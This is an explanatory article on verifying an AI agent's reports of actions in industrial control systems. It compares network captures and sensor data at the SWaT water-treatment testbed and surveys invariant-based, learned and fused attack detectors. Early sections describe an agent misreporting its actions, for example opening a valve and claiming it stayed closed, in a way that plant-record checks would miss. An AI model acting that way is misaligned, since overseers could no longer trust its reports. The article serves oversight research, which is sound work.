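# Checking an AI agent's reported actions in industrial control against network logs and physical sensors

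## What records does a plant keep of an action, and what is SWaT?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, networks, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process, such as treating water or generating electricity. Such a plant keeps several records of its operation. Network equipment can capture the messages that pass between the computers, and a database stores the sensor measurements. These records have to be consistent with each other because the process obeys physical laws. For example, if a valve let water into a sealed tank for five minutes, the tank should hold more water than before. Security researchers detect attacks by looking for commands, device states and measurements that could not all be true.

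The same comparison might also help check an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other programs. An agent with access to plant equipment can open a valve and then report that it did so. The people responsible for the plant may be unable to inspect the model directly, but they have the plant's records. How well those records can confirm or contradict the agent's report depends on what each one measures and where in the plant it comes from.

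### The parts of a control system

The basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, the set point, and sends a signal to an actuator, a device such as a valve, pump or motor that changes the process. The change affects the next measurement, and the loop repeats. A cycle may take milliseconds or minutes.

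The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps and valves according to a stored program. PLCs can run a process for long periods with little human involvement. Above them, the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers data from many controllers and lets operators send commands back. Operators watch the process and change set points through a set of screens called the human-machine interface (HMI). The historian is the plant's database of past sensor measurements and actuator states, together called process variables. Supervisory computers commonly fill these records by polling, which means requesting current values from field devices at fixed intervals. NIST gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as examples.

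Engineers usually arrange this equipment in layers. One common scheme, the Purdue model, sorts it into levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the company's office computers at the top. The layering matters for security, and it also limits the evidence, because a device that captures traffic at one level records only the messages that pass there.

### The SWaT plant

Much of the public evidence on checks of this kind comes from one small plant in Singapore, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT). iTrust, a cyber security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, runs the plant. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, Singapore's Ministry of Defence funded the plant, the national water agency PUB gave guidance, and the plant opened on 18 March 2015. It is a scaled-down but working plant that purifies about 19 litres of water a minute.

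The water passes through six stages. Stage 1 draws raw water into a storage tank, and stage 2 adds chemicals to disinfect it and balance its pH. Stage 3 pushes it through ultrafiltration membranes, which hold back particles larger than 0.1 micrometres. In stage 4, ultraviolet lamps remove the remaining chlorine, which would otherwise damage the stage 5 membranes. Stage 5 uses reverse osmosis to split the flow into clean water and a reject stream. Stage 6 stores both and uses the reject water to wash the stage 3 membranes. The clean water goes back to stage 1 or to WADI, a water distribution testbed that iTrust also runs.

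Each stage has its own PLC. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) reports that each PLC has a backup, bringing the total to twelve PLCs. A SCADA workstation supervises the whole plant and can override the PLC programs and take manual control.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes the two networks that connect these machines. Level 0 is a ring inside each stage that links the PLC to a remote input/output unit, which is wired to the stage's sensors and actuators. Level 1 is a star, with switches that connect the PLCs to one another and to the SCADA workstation, the HMI and the historian. A PLC that needs a reading from another stage must request it over Level 1. For example, the stage 1 PLC gets the water level in the stage 3 tank from the stage 3 PLC and uses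 it to control the pump that empties the stage 1 tank.

Published counts of the plant's devices differ. Adepu and Mathur give 42 sensors and actuators, while *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives 68. iTrust, which operates the plant, gives 51 in the description of its first dataset. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) list all 51 by name in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, including the backup pumps and one pump that the plant did not yet have. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in what each author counted.

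SWaT is popular because owners of real plants seldom release their data and could hardly let strangers attack their equipment, and many research testbeds simulate part of the process. At SWaT, researchers can load their own code into the controllers, launch attacks and watch what happens to actual water. *SWaT* (2016), the paper that presented the testbed, lists uses that include studying attacks, assessing detection algorithms and defences, and studying how a failure in one control system spreads to another that depends on it. iTrust also gives researchers recordings of the plant in operation. When Goh and colleagues prepared the first of these, they knew of no other public dataset that contained both network traffic and physical measurements from a realistic and sufficiently complex plant. However, SWaT is a single plant with one process, far smaller than a city's, so a method that works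 there may not work in a refinery.

### One valve, from decision to stored reading

In the first stage of SWaT, a motorised valve, MV101, lets raw water into the tank T101. The flow meter FIT101 measures the water coming in, and the level sensor LIT101 measures how full the tank is. Normally the stage's PLC, PLC1, opens the valve when the level drops to a low mark and closes it at a high mark. Suppose instead that someone at the SCADA workstation takes manual control to open the valve.

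The workstation sends a message over Level 1 to PLC1. A capture device on that network can copy the message into the network record. An entry in the traffic logs that Goh and colleagues collected can hold the time, the source and destination addresses, the tag of the sensor or actuator, and the value transmitted.

PLC1 accepts the new value and sends a signal through the Level 0 ring and the remote input/output unit to the valve's motor. This signal doesn't cross Level 1, so a capture taken there will miss it. In automatic operation, PLC1 opens the valve by the same route without a supervisory command, so a valve that moves with no command in the Level 1 capture is not suspicious in itself.

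The motor then turns the valve, which takes a few seconds. In the stored data, a motorised valve has the value 1 when closed, 2 when open and 0 while in transition, which lasts less than ten seconds (Umer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*). Water starts to move through the pipe and the FIT101 reading rises from near zero. Umer and colleagues treat any reading of 0.5 or more as flow. The tank level responds last and most slowly, since it depends on the inflow, the outflow and the size of the tank. If the outlet pump is also running, the level may hardly rise, or may fall.

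Throughout, the historian stores the state of MV101 and the readings of FIT101 and LIT101, which together make up the sensor record. For the first SWaT dataset, it stored them once a second.

### Four facts about a command

Anyone checking records has to treat the everyday statement "the valve was opened" as four separate facts, because any of them can be true while the next is false.

| Fact | Record that bears on it | What the record leaves open |
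|---|---|---|
| Command sent | The message in the network capture | Who or what caused the message |
| Command accepted | The controller's reply in the network capture | Whether the device received the signal |
| Device moved | The valve state in the historian | Whether the stored state is the true position |
| Process responded | Flow and level readings in the historian | Which cause produced the change |

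A captured command identifies a network address, but it does not prove who sent the command. Adepu, Palleti and colleagues (2019) point out in *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System*, their study of WADI, that Modbus, a common industrial protocol, has no passwords or authorisation. Any machine that can reach a Modbus device can write to it. Urbina and colleagues note that SWaT's Level 0 ring also lacks authentication.

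OPC UA, a standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, allows for the possibility that a command is accepted but the device does not move. A client program writes a value to a server, which passes it on to the device. The OPC Foundation, which publishes the standard, notes that a server can sometimes write only to an intermediate system and cannot tell whether the device itself changed. The server should then return a success code that marks the write as unverified. Software that checks only for "success" in the reply will miss that distinction.

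Assuming that equipment moved because a command was sent can lead to a serious accident. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. Operators thought the valve was closed, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours.

One remedy is a read-back, which means reading the device's state after a command to check that it took effect. But a read-back is also a message and can be false. Urbina and colleagues staged such an attack on SWaT, using the pump that adds acid to the water. The pump kept running after it was commanded to switch off, but returned messages stating that it was off. A test based on the water's pH detected the attack.

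In their notation, at time $k$ the controller issues a command $u_k$, the actuator produces a physical change $v_k$, the process has a true value $z_k$ and the sensor sends a reading $y_k$. In a plant that works as designed, $v_k$ corresponds to $u_k$, and $y_k$ equals $z_k$ apart from noise. If a valve is jammed or hijacked, $v_k$ no longer corresponds to $u_k$, and if a sensor is faulty or forged, $y_k$ no longer matches $z_k$. No database contains $v_k$ or $z_k$, so an investigator has to infer what the valve and the water actually did from the commands, the readings and whatever state the device returned.

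Both kinds of record also have gaps. The historian keeps only samples, and only of the variables someone configured it to collect. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization*, found that over 95 per cent of the SWaT messages that carry process variables stay at the control level and do not appear in supervisory records. Network captures contain much more, though not always in readable form. Sheng and colleagues show a SWaT packet in which Wireshark, the standard traffic analysis program, separates the protocol's fields but leaves the plant's values as an undivided block of bytes. The layout of those bytes depends on how engineers configured the plant, and the documentation may be out of date or missing.

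### The agent report, and two different questions

An AI agent at the supervisory level would add two more records. The execution log lists the commands or tool calls the agent issued, and ideally a separate program writes it. The agent report is the agent's own account, in text or structured fields, of what it did and why.

Suppose an agent reports, "Opened MV101 to refill the tank; valve open, level rising." The report claims that a command was sent, the valve opened and the water level is rising, and it gives a reason for the action. An auditor can check the command against the execution log, along with its acceptance if the log keeps replies, and can check the valve state and water level against the historian. No instrument in the plant measures the reason. The report could also be wrong without any intent to mislead. If the agent reported an open valve because it received a success code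 for an unverified write, it made the same mistake as the Three Mile Island operators.

Checking plant records against one another was first used to catch intruders tampering with commands or readings. The detector needs no account from the intruder. It compares the records with each other or with a model of the process, and raises an alarm when they conflict. The model often consists of invariants, which are conditions on process variables that must hold if the plant is working as designed. Urbina and colleagues describe such models as a way to "confirm that the control commands sent to the field were executed correctly", which is close to verifying a claim about an action.

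An agent with permission to act can misreport what it did even when all the plant's records match. It might claim an action that it never took, or leave one out. If an agent opened MV101 with a legitimate command and reported that it had left the valve closed, water would flow and the network capture would match the historian. A detector built for intruders would raise no alarm, because it does not compare those records with the agent's report. That comparison requires records that the agent could not have written or altered, but an agent that works from a supervisory computer may have access to many of the plant's records.

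## How do physical rules expose a false reading or command?

To find a conflict between plant records, a detector needs a description of how the records relate during normal operation. At SWaT, invariants supply much of that description. The detector doesn't need examples of past attacks, because the invariants describe normal operation.

### Rules about valves, pumps and flow

In the first stage of SWaT, for example, water should be moving through the pipe when the valve MV101 is open, so the flow meter FIT101 should read above a small threshold. Adepu and Mathur call this a state-dependent invariant because it applies only while the plant is in a particular state, here with the valve open. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) has a similar rule for pumps, in which a running pump passes roughly its nominal flow and a stopped pump passes none.

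If the historian shows valve MV101 open and flow meter FIT101 at zero, the valve may have jammed shut or someone may have forged its reported state. The flow meter may also be broken, its reading may be forged, or the water supply may have failed. The invariant can't distinguish these cases. It shows only that the two values don't match a plant in working order, so someone has to find the cause.

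Nijsse and colleagues warn that switching can briefly violate even simple rules like this one in a healthy plant, because neither the valve nor the flow responds at once. A detector has to wait for the transition to finish or tolerate short violations. Otherwise, it will raise an alarm at nearly every valve movement.

State-dependent invariants can also link different stages. PLC1 starts the pump P101 when the tank in stage 3 runs low, and the flow meter FIT201 measures the water that leaves. The pump's state therefore has to agree with both the tank level and the flow reading. If someone forges only one of these values, a rule that connects them can expose the forgery because the others are unchanged.

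Some of these rules come from the controllers' program rather than from physics. For example, PLC1 opens MV101 only when the water falls to the low mark, but water would also enter the tank if the valve opened earlier. During a 2016 exercise, attackers switched PLC2 to manual mode and altered the chemical dosing. Adepu and Mathur's detector caught them because the new set points differed from those in its rules. An operator who changed the same set points for a good reason would presumably have triggered the same alarm. If an AI agent with permission to override the program breaks one of the program's rules, it has done something unusual, but its report may still be true. If its report conflicts with a physical rule, either the report or one of the readings is probably wrong, or some equipment has failed.

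### The water balance of a tank

Adepu and Mathur also use state-agnostic invariants, which must hold whatever state the valves and pumps are in. They derived one for each tank in SWaT, all with the same mathematical form, which follows from conservation of mass.

Take a tank with straight sides and a base of area $A$. If water enters at rate $Q_{in}$ and leaves at rate $Q_{out}$, the volume in the tank changes at the rate $Q_{in} - Q_{out}$. Volume is area times height, so the level $h$ obeys

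$$A \frac{dh}{dt} = Q_{in} - Q_{out}.$$

A computer works in steps. Over a step of length $\Delta t$, short enough for the flows to stay nearly constant, the net volume added is $(Q_{in} - Q_{out})\,\Delta t$. Dividing by the area gives the change in level. Adepu and Mathur write the result as

$$x(k+1) = x(k) + \alpha\,(u_i(k) - u_o(k)),$$

where $x(k)$ is the true level at step $k$, $u_i$ and $u_o$ are the inflow and outflow, and $\alpha = \Delta t / A$ converts a flow into a change of level. (In this equation $u$ is a flow of water and not a command.) Urbina and colleagues used steps of one second, and Nijsse and colleagues used five.

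The flows can come from meters, but Urbina and colleagues used a simpler source, the control actions themselves. The valve and pump at this tank are either on or off, so each flow is a constant when its device is on and zero otherwise. Their model can therefore predict the water level directly from the controller's commands. For example, if the controller ordered the valve open and the pump off, the level should rise at a known rate.

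The detector compares the predicted level $\hat{x}$ with the sensor's reading $y$. The difference is the residual. It is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and the model leaves things out, so Adepu and Mathur average its size over $n$ readings and compare the average with a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{x}(i) - y(i)| > \epsilon.$$

If the average exceeds the threshold, the detector treats the tank as under attack. They chose the threshold by experiment.

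An example attack on SWaT shows why the test is useful. The attacker fixed the LIT101 reading at 790 mm while the real level in tank T101 was falling. Because the false reading indicated enough water in T101, PLC1 started pump P101 as usual when the stage 3 tank ran low, and kept it running.

This example uses simplified numbers, not SWaT's own, to show how the residual grows. Suppose the tank's base is one square metre, the inlet valve is shut, and the pump removes half a litre a second. One litre spread over a square metre is 1 mm deep, so the level falls by 0.5 mm every second. The detector starts from 790 mm and calculates each new level from its own previous estimate.

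| Seconds elapsed | True level (mm) | Predicted level (mm) | LIT101 reading (mm) | Average residual so far (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 789.5 | 789.5 | 790 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 785 | 785 | 790 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 780 | 780 | 790 | 5.25 |
| 60 | 760 | 760 | 790 | 15.25 |

With a threshold of 5 mm, the alarm comes after 20 seconds. A level of 790 mm is normal, so a check for out-of-range readings would find nothing. The reading is suspect because it stays at 790 mm while the pump is removing water.

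In the SWaT attack, once the real level had dropped to about 150 mm, the tank no longer held enough water to supply the pump. The flow at FIT201 fell to zero although P101 was still on, and the pump became noisy. These readings would also violate a rule that a running pump must produce flow, but by then the pump is running dry and may overheat. In the simplified example, the tank balance would trigger an alarm about 21 minutes before the water got that low.

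### Adding up small residuals

In the table the detector relies on its own running estimate of the level, so a slight error in the assumed flow adds up, and after a few hours the estimate may be far off even in a plant that is working normally. A detector can avoid this drift by starting each prediction from the latest sensor reading. But in the example it would predict 789.5 mm and read 790 mm every second, so the residual would stay at 0.5 mm for as long as the attack lasted.

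Urbina and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing such a residual. A stateless test looks at each one separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1 mm, a steady residual of 0.5 mm will never trigger it. A stateful test keeps a running statistic, so a small discrepancy counts for more the longer it lasts. The usual choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta).$$

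Here $r_k$ is the residual at step $k$ and $\delta$ is an allowance for ordinary error. At each step the detector adds the size of the residual to a running sum, subtracts the allowance, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative. In normal operation the residuals are on average smaller than the allowance, so the sum keeps returning to zero. When the sum exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the detector raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

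Suppose in the example the residual normally averages 0.1 mm, the allowance is 0.2 mm and the threshold is 3 mm. During the attack the sum grows by 0.3 mm a second and passes the threshold in the eleventh second, when it reaches 3.3 mm. In their test on a SWaT tank, Urbina and colleagues set the allowance at 0.002, with the level in metres, which kept the sum close to zero when there was no attack. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a low threshold produces frequent false alarms and a high one lets attacks through.

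Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests on real equipment, using a rough model of the water's acidity. The model predicts that pH will fall by 0.1 per step, starting 35 steps after the acid pump is switched on, and rise by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it is switched off. They set the thresholds so that each test had a 1 per cent probability of a false alarm. Both tests raised an alarm when the researchers forged the pH reading, but only the cumulative test detected the attack on the pump, which kept running while it reported that it was off.

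### Rules from the design and models from data

Someone has to supply the invariants. The researchers who built Distributed Attack Detection (DAD), an invariant-based detector from iTrust, wrote theirs by hand from the PLC code, operator manuals and design documents, according to Raman and Mathur (2023) in *AICrit*. DAD's rules run inside the PLCs and, according to iTrust's *Technologies*, in separate devices wired to the sensors and actuators. An alarm from such a rule is easy to interpret because it refers to a known relation between named pieces of equipment.

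A hand-written detector covers only what its designers thought of and could express as rules. In the 2016 exercise, Adepu and Mathur's detector missed an attacker who opened a backwash valve when no backwash was under way, because their rules did not include the backwash process. It also missed a chemical dosing pump that ran when it should have stayed in reserve, because no rule concerned the water's chemistry. Some of the physics is also too complicated for a simple equation. SWaT measures pH before and after the ultrafiltration membranes, but DAD has no invariant linking the two readings, because nobody has an accurate mathematical model of how the membranes change the pH.

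A learned model can fill such a gap if the plant has recorded enough normal operation. AICrit, another iTrust detector, has two parts, AiBox and RuleBox. AiBox trains neural networks to forecast sensor readings. One network predicts the next LIT101 value from the current values of LIT101, FIT101 and FIT201. The tank balance uses the same quantities, but the network learns how they relate from data, without being given the tank's area. AiBox then applies a cumulative-sum test to the forecast errors, with separate limits for readings that are too high and too low. RuleBox uses decision trees, which split data by a series of yes-or-no conditions, to find rules such as the tank levels at which MV101 opens and closes.

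Raman and Mathur report that AICrit detected 23 of 27 attacks, with no false alarms, in a 2021 exercise in which outside teams attacked SWaT. Two of the four attacks it missed had no physical effect, such as closing a valve that was already closed. During a third, the detector received no data because the attackers had already brought down the historian. The published detection rate of 95.83 per cent, or 23 of 24, excludes these three. In the fourth, attackers started a pump before the stage 3 tank needed water. They also opened the valve downstream, as the plant would have done, and AICrit found no broken rule. DAD had the same overall detection rate in that exercise, so on this evidence a learned model can match careful work by hand.

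However, a learned model reflects only the plant that produced its data. Before the exercise, engineers replaced the ultrafiltration membranes, which greatly changed a pressure sensor's readings, so Raman and Mathur had to retrain AICrit to avoid false alarms. They also describe an earlier detector based on a probabilistic neural network. On benchmark data it detected 99.29 per cent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 0.002 per cent. On the live plant it detected 1.3 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose to 87.14 per cent. They blame ageing components, brief glitches in the data and the changing behaviour of the plant. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the high scores on recorded SWaT data that make up much of the literature. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) discusses the difficulties of using such detectors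 in practice.

Software can also mine, or extract, explicit invariants from plant data. Nijsse and colleagues found that five mined invariants detected 12 of the 35 attacks in their SWaT data, and nine detected 20. They cite an audit by Cho and colleagues in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 attacks. Adding rules helps, but some of the missed attacks took place where the plant has no meter, and a rule cannot test a quantity that isn't measured. Other missed attacks shifted values by no more than the normal noise.

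Researchers have tried to generate rules that have the meaning of hand-written ones without the labour of writing them. iTrust's AEGIS generates invariants from a plant's engineering diagrams. In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a large language model to propose relations between devices from plant documents. The model only has to identify which variables depend on which and in what general form, not the exact coefficients. Because language models invent plausible relations that don't exist, a statistical test then discards proposals that don't fit recorded data. They report 29 true detections on SWaT and 13 on the WADI water distribution testbed, with no false alarms on either. These are very good results, but they come from recorded datasets, and a live trial would be more convincing.

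### The 2022 exercise

DAD and AICrit have different blind spots, so iTrust combined DAD's invariants with AICrit's learned models in a detector called Fusion. It was used in the Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown, an exercise that iTrust held from 12 to 20 September 2022. Fusion read sensor values and actuator states from the SWaT historian once a second and applied both the invariants and the models to them. It did not analyse network traffic.

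iTrust's red team, the group playing the attackers, carried out 22 successful attacks on SWaT. They launched 18 remotely through the plant's network. Of the other four, two were physical attacks inside the plant and two mixed physical and network methods. Before each attack, a team member told the judges what the target and aim were, so there was a clear record to score the detectors against. Plant operators stopped the attacks before they could do damage. In an attempt to overflow a tank, for example, they stepped in when the water reached 1,250 mm. They left ten minutes between attacks for the plant to recover.

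The Fusion detector caught 19 of the 22 attacks and raised three false alarms, all while the plant was returning to normal after an attack. Four commercial intrusion detection systems monitored the same exercise, and each detected fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. iTrust withheld the names of these systems under a confidentiality agreement.

That comparison probably makes the Fusion detector look better than it is. The vendors received five days of normal traffic and plant data to learn how SWaT normally behaves. DAD and AICrit had already been developed and trained on SWaT, so iTrust could use the same five days to look for false alarms and adjust its thresholds. The content of the Fusion detector's alerts is a fairer point in its favour. When an attacker falsified the level in the stage 3 tank, the Fusion detector reported an abnormal change in the sensor LIT301. One commercial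 product also detected the attack, but reported abnormal traffic from a network address to PLC3. The first message is much easier for an operator to act on, but the second points towards the machine that sent the false value, which the sensor record can't do.

The three missed attacks had little or no visible effect on the process:

- An attacker tried to drain the stage 4 tank by keeping a pump running. The level was between its low and high marks, where the plant's own program allows this, and the attack ended before the level reached the low mark.
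- An attacker tried to cut off the flow into a stage 6 tank by closing its inlet valve and opening a backwash valve. The backwash valve opened at the wrong time, but the process itself did not change.
- An attacker set the reading for the same tank to below 250 mm. A backwash had already lowered the real level below 250 mm, so the false reading was close to the truth. (The published results are inconsistent here, since they also list this attack as one that AICrit alone detected.)

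iTrust's explanation is that the detector looks for abnormal behaviour in the process, and in these cases there was none. This is reasonable for a system meant to protect the plant from harm. It is less satisfactory for checking whether somebody did what they said they did. In the second case a valve really moved, out of sequence, and the detector raised no alarm. The attack resembles the backwash valve that Adepu and Mathur's detector had missed six years earlier, and a rule about when that valve may open could have caught it.

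AICrit did better with an attack that the plant could not record directly. Someone opened the drain valve of tank T101 by hand while pump P101 was running and the valve downstream was open. SWaT's drain valves do not report their state to the PLCs, so neither the historian nor any network message showed that the drain was open. But AICrit had learned how fast the tank's level, measured by LIT101, falls when P101 runs. With the drain open, the level fell faster than the pump alone could lower it, and AICrit raised an alarm. The alarm could not identify the drain valve as the cause, since a leak of the same size would have produced the same readings.

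Each half of the detector also caught attacks that the other missed. For example, only DAD's rules detected the attacks on the pump P601 and the valve MV304. Combining the two halves therefore catches more attacks than using either alone, but operators have no established way to decide whether an alert from only one half is a real attack or a false alarm, and iTrust did not resolve this problem.

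## Does adding network traffic to sensor data catch more attacks?

The invariants and learned models described so far use only the historian's data. Some researchers have built detectors that also use the network record, hoping to catch attacks that leave a trace in only one of the two sources. In published comparisons on SWaT, the combined detectors generally do better. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from the traffic itself, partly because of how the researchers built their models and what the SWaT recordings contain.

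### The SWaT recordings

iTrust has released several recordings of SWaT, and researchers who want attacks together with both kinds of record mostly use two of them. The December 2015 release covers 11 days of continuous operation, of which 7 were normal and 4 included attacks. The December 2019 release covers three normal hours and one hour in which malware ran on the plant's engineering workstation. Some of that malware copied data out of the historian and some disrupted the process. The recordings from 2017, 2020 and 2023 contain no attacks.

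iTrust launched 41 attacks in 2015, and five of them had no physical impact. *Using Temporal and Topological Features for Intrusion Detection in Operational Networks* (2019) sorts the other 36 by their targets. In 26 of them the attackers went after a single point in a single stage, such as one sensor or one pump. The other ten involved several points, several stages or both. In attack 3, for example, the attackers raised the LIT101 reading by 1 mm every second. In attack 30 they kept the pump P101 and the valve MV101 on while fixing the LIT101 reading at 700 mm.

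### Putting both streams on one timeline

In *An Anomaly Detection Using Multi-Modal Datasets in Industrial Control Systems*, a conference paper from December 2025, Kim, An and colleagues report that the historian stores one row of values a second, while the traffic log from Level 1 has about 350 packets a second. They grouped the packets by second, using the historian's seconds as the reference, and summarised each group by the number of packets, the ratio of requests to replies and the mix of function codes (numbers that identify an operation, such as a read or a write).

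A few months later, the same team changed the method in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework for Multimodal Data in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026). They cut the traffic into sequences of 150 messages, starting a new one every 100 messages. Each sequence gets the timestamp of its last message. If several sequences end in the same second, the program averages their results. It discards any second that has data from only one stream.

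Even when the clocks match, effects appear later in the data than their causes, because the process responds with a delay. A ten-second window can contain a command and the valve's movement, but the level will have changed by only a few millimetres. The model therefore needs either longer windows or features that include some history.

Researchers also have to decide what to extract from the traffic. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, used mostly metadata in one version of their detector, because encryption often hides the contents of packets. For every ten seconds they computed the number and size of messages, the number of machines each device communicated with, and the entropy of the source ports:

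$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the traffic that came from port $i$. The entropy is zero if all the traffic came from one port and grows as it spreads over more ports.

Features like these can reveal a new machine or a burst of messages. They are much less useful against a forged reading, which can have the same size, source and destination as a true one. *Representation Learning for Content-Sensitive Anomaly Detection in Industrial Networks* (2022) plots traffic statistics for the December 2019 attacks, and the graph does not show the disruption of the sensor readings. A detector would have to decode the values inside the messages to find it.

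### Joining data, features or verdicts

Once the streams share a timeline, a detector can combine them at three points.

A detector can combine network traffic and sensor data before analyzing them. For each second, it puts the process variables and traffic features in one row and gives that row to a single model. *Unsupervised cyber-physical intrusion detection and localization in water distribution systems* describes a detector of this type that combines process, supervisory and communication data in one representation.

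A detector can also join learned features. A separate neural network, the encoder, compresses each stream into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and a further network works on the two vectors together. Kim and colleagues' 2025 model does this, although they call it late fusion, a term that usually means joining verdicts. Their 2026 model adds canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given the sensor vector $z_s$ and the network vector $z_n$, CCA finds weights $a$ and $b$ that make the two weighted sums rise and fall together as closely as possible:

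$$\max_{a,\,b}\; \mathrm{corr}(a^{\top} z_s,\; b^{\top} z_n)$$

The model receives both these correlated sums and the original vectors, because an anomaly in only one stream might not show up in the correlations.

The last option is to run two complete detectors and combine their results. In 2026, Kim and colleagues tested averaging the two anomaly scores. Averaging can hide a strong signal in one stream. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, a sensor score of 0.9 and a network score of 0.05 average to 0.475, which is too low to trigger an alarm. Triggering an alarm when either detector does avoids this problem, but it also lets through the false alarms of both.

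Pordelkhaki (2025) trained a model on network traffic and process data together, but the model monitors only traffic once deployed. This would suit a network monitor with no access to the historian, but such a monitor can't check traffic against process data while the plant is operating.

### Inside one combined detector

In *Cyber-physical anomaly detection a deep adversarial fusion of sensor and network data*, Pinto, Herrera and colleagues (2026) describe a system that joins learned features. They trained it on the seven normal days of the December 2015 release and tested it on the four days with attacks.

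The sensor input combines the 51 process variables with 40 rolling statistics, such as the mean and maximum over the previous 120 seconds, and 24 copies of readings from 10, 20 or 30 seconds earlier, for a total of 115 features. The network input has 24 features, each a device value decoded from the messages. Interpolation between neighbouring values fills any gaps, so the filled values depend partly on a later message that a live detector would not yet have. The model reads both inputs in ten-second windows, with a new window starting every second.

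Pinto and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each stream beforehand. Each encoder is a variational autoencoder built from long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, which are designed for sequences. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. A variational autoencoder compresses each window into a probability distribution, here with 64 dimensions, instead of a single point.

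The two compressed versions then pass through cross-attention, which lets the model weigh parts of one stream according to the contents of the other. In its standard form, the query $Q$ comes from one stream, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the other, and the output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns these matches into weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Pinto and colleagues apply this in both directions.

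From the combined result, the model rebuilds the sensor data and the network data separately. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish real data from rebuilt data, which pushes the model towards more accurate reconstructions. The anomaly score of a window is its reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original numbers $x_i$ and the rebuilt ones $\hat{x}_i$:

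$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

The model was trained only on normal data, so it should reconstruct abnormal data poorly. In attack 11, for instance, the attackers forced the flow reading FIT401 to zero, and the reconstruction error rose sharply.

The system detected 24 of 26 attacks, eight of them with a delay of up to a minute. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.87. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attack window scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. At the chosen threshold, precision (the share of alarm windows that belonged to attacks) was 85 per cent, and recall (the share of attack windows that raised an alarm) was 79 per cent. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.82. False alarms covered 7,017 windows, or nearly two hours in total.

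These results depend on Pinto and colleagues' decisions to leave out 15 of the 41 attacks and to set the threshold using the test data, aiming to flag 9 per cent of it. They knew that about 12 per cent of the recording was attack time, which operators of a real plant would not know. Setting the threshold this way also hides any general change in the plant between training and testing, because if all the errors rise, the threshold rises with them.

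One of the two attacks it missed, attack 1, is worrying for anyone who wants to check reported actions. The attackers opened valve MV101 when it was closed. Pinto and colleagues explain that a small change at a single point didn't raise the overall error enough. The error is an average over all the features, so one wrong valve state barely changes it.

They also tested reduced versions of the model:

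| Version | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Network only | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Both, joined without attention | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Both, without the discriminator | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Full model | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The full model beats the sensor-only version by 0.08 in AUC and 0.11 in F1. Adding network data without attention layers raised AUC by only 0.02 and F1 by 0.03. Most of the improvement appeared once the model had attention layers, and Pinto and colleagues don't describe a sensor-only version with comparable layers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model rather than the network traffic. Pinto and colleagues also don't list which attacks the sensor-only version missed, so these results don't show which attacks the traffic helped to catch.

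### Gains in other studies

Combining network traffic with sensor data predates these models. In *A Deep Multi-Modal Cyber-Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Bahadoripour, MacDonald and Karimipour (2023) reported a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.98 on SWaT using both streams, better than with one stream alone. Berge and Li (2024) also compared models on SWaT data in *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning*, and concluded more cautiously that combining the streams was a promising way to broaden detection.

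Canonico, Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, provide the clearest evidence that adding network traffic helps. Their system raises an alarm if the number of abnormal network conversations in a time window exceeds a limit, or if the detector for any part of the plant finds abnormal sensor data. They tested it on the December 2019 release, which contains two types of attack. The first type produced 72,095 malicious conversations, and their best network model detected it well, with an F1 of 0.886 on the attack class. The second produced only 32, and no network model had an F1 above 0.003. All the abnormal sensor readings in their test came from the second type, so the sensor detector could catch what the network detector missed.

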